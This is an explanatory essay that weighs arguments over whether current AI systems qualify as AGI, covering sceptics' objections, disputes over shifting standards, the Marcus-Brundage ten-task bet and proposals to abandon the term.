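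They give three main reasons for denying that current systems qualify. First, developers can game benchmarks by training models on the test or something very like it, and the models then do worse on slightly different problems. Second, the economic effects are small. They cite economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI would raise productivity by at most 0.66 per cent over ten years, and studies from 2023 that found models could reliably do only a small part of most jobs. Third, machines may reach the same answers as people by a different route. In the 1960s, psychologists trained pigeons to pick out photographs that contained people. The pigeons could also do this with new photographs, but nobody concluded that they could reason abstractly.

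Quattrociocchi and colleagues give one example about judging whether a news source is reliable. Models and people often reached the same verdict, but when the evidence was thin or contradictory, people became less confident and the models did not. The researchers conclude that the models were producing plausible text rather than evaluating the sources.

The argument about mechanisms is the weakest, because it conflicts with the definition they defend. They cite Legg and Hutter's formula as an early account of what AGI means, but the formula doesn't depend on how an agent produces its actions. The examples also support the argument less than they seem to. To find out whether a pigeon has an abstract idea of a person, an experimenter has to give it harder tests, which provide more evidence about its behaviour. Overconfidence also shows in the models' answers, so an examiner could detect it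 without knowing what happens inside them.

Their history is also too simple. Gubrud's 1997 definition already referred to industrial and military work, and Voss's 2002 definition referred to learning, so an economic definition is not simply a recent weakening of the original idea. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also object to economic definitions but use economic evidence against AGI. That evidence is weak if AGI means flexible thinking, because productivity could stay low for years while firms worked out how to use a machine that could think flexibly.

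Some of their evidence is weaker now. They dismissed the Erdős problems that AI had solved by early 2026 as partly obscure, and said that the solutions mostly recombined existing techniques. The Riemann hypothesis is not obscure, though its proof may also only recombine what mathematicians already knew. According to Torres, the number theorist Filippo Nuccio told Quanta that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. But a combination on that scale, which no person had found, is hard to distinguish from originality.

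Agents have also improved at paid work, but their failures on long freelance projects still support Quattrociocchi and colleagues' claim that machines have trouble with long tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* gives some support to their claim about reliability, because even the best models sometimes get one version of an easy question wrong while answering the others correctly.

So the two sides disagree more about how many gaps a general intelligence may have than about what the machines can do. *Turing cycles*, a blog post on the exchange, describes human-level intelligence as a tangle of related abilities and concludes that the answer may be yes in one sense and no in another. That is true but unhelpful until someone specifies the senses.

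### Moving the standard

Each side accuses the other of changing the standard to suit itself. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that enthusiasts lowered it. The consulting firm Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* accuses sceptics of raising it towards superintelligence, and gives Marcus as an example. Marcus helped develop the educated-adult definition, but when Huang made his claim, Marcus pointed to a much harder list of ten tasks. The example is only partly fair, because although Marcus did switch standards, he had published the ten tasks in 2024, almost a year before the definition came out.

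Changing a standard can be reasonable. Deep Blue showed that a narrow machine could play chess well, so it made sense to stop treating chess as a sign of general intelligence. But it is suspicious to reject every test as soon as a machine passes it, without showing that a narrow system could have passed too, because then no result would ever count as evidence for AGI. Enthusiasts make the opposite mistake when they look through a new model's results and announce the most impressive one as evidence for AGI.

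To see how misleading the second mistake can be, suppose an AGI would pass a certain test 80 per cent of the time and a narrower system 10 per cent of the time. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 8. Now suppose a company runs twenty such tests and announces only that its model has passed one. If the results are independent, a narrower system has an 88 per cent chance of passing at least one of the twenty. An AGI is almost certain to pass at least one, so the announcement has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.1.

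Choosing the test in advance avoids this problem. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky makes this argument about the Riemann hypothesis in a post quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026). People had named the hypothesis as a warning sign for decades, which is a good answer to a sceptic who could ask, after earlier results, whether AI was only solving famous problems that happened to suit it. But those people had dangerous AI in mind, and a system could be dangerous without being general, so their choice of test does not settle whether the proof is a sign of general intelligence.

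### The ten tasks

Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, set a broader test on 30 December 2024. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, they bet on whether AI would be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. They agreed that doing eight of them would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI.

| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adult | follow a new film and know when to laugh; answer questions about a new novel; write engaging, accurate obituaries and short biographies; learn almost any new video game within hours |
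| Expert | write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for someone who may not be a programmer |
| Most proficient people | write a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize; write a screenplay good enough for an Oscar; make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize; turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form a computer can check |

The bet's rules deal with several of the problems above. The tasks cannot be split among ten completely separate systems, though developers may adapt a system to each task with modest resources, such as a million dollars of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. Judges chosen by both men will decide the outcome. The bet leaves out robotics, partly because Brundage had paid less attention to it.

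If Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to charity, and if Marcus loses, he gives $2,000. At those odds, Brundage would need to be about 91 per cent confident of winning for the bet to be worthwhile. In early 2025, *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, on the forecasting site Metaculus, put his chance at only 17 per cent. Marcus predicted that no single system would do more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025, according to *2025 in AI predictions*.

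The bet is still open, but AI has made clear progress on some of the tasks. ARC-AGI-3 resembles the video game task, although its games are much simpler than most commercial ones. AI has also converted long proofs into Lean, but to count, a system has to convert all of 20 test papers from different areas of mathematics. The Riemann proof may deserve the greatest prizes, but the relevant task allows "little or no human involvement", and Alpöge's months of guidance probably exceed that. OpenAI's results from single prompts meet that condition better, but the judges would have to decide whether any of them is important enough.

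None of this shows whether a machine can write an Oscar-worthy screenplay, but almost no one who has ever lived could write one. Someone who managed all four tasks for ordinary adults and both for experts would have six, and to reach eight they would need two of the tasks for the most proficient people, such as writing a great book and a great screenplay. Passing would therefore be strong evidence of AGI under almost any definition based on human performance, but failing would be weak evidence against it. If Marcus wins because AI has done only seven tasks, that won't show that AI falls short of an educated adult.

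### Dropping the term

In 2025, Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues proposed that researchers stop treating AGI as the guiding goal of AI research. They argued that the term makes researchers seem to agree when they don't, encourages badly designed experiments, and makes political choices about what AI should do look technical. They recommended pursuing many specific goals instead and involving more people in choosing them.

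Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued the same year that AGI is not a milestone, because no level of ability will suddenly transform the economy. They contrasted it with the first nuclear explosion, which was unmistakable. In their view, if a company announced AGI, businesses and governments would have no particular reason to act differently the next day, because the effects would depend on how people slowly put the technology to use.

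The events of autumn 2026 fit this prediction quite well. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, explained to Fortune's readers why the market did not care about Huang's claim. Marcus noted that Anthropic's share price hardly moved in after-hours trading on the news of the Riemann proof. But investors may have ignored Huang because they did not believe him, in which case their indifference doesn't show how they would react to AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is also mainly about economic effects. Someone who worries that a machine could escape human control may have good reason to want a warning before it reaches a certain level of ability, even if the economy takes decades to adjust.

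In June 2026, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving argued that the vagueness of the term "AGI" should trouble us less, because a target may start to look vague only when one gets close to it. Sailors a thousand miles out in the Atlantic know what "reaching Ireland" means, but once they are among the rocks and small islands off the coast, they may argue about whether they have arrived. Similarly, nobody in 1997 needed an exact definition to know that Deep Blue was not AGI.

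Irving's point explains why the disagreement has become more heated, but the term's vagueness is not a reliable sign that AGI is close. Gubrud and Voss meant different things by "AGI" when no machine came near either meaning, and a confused idea can seem clear simply because nobody has to apply it yet. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues' advice to name specific goals is therefore useful even to someone who thinks AGI is near and wants to keep the word. Marcus and Brundage disagree strongly about the prospects for AGI, but their judges will only have to count the tasks, without deciding what AGI is.
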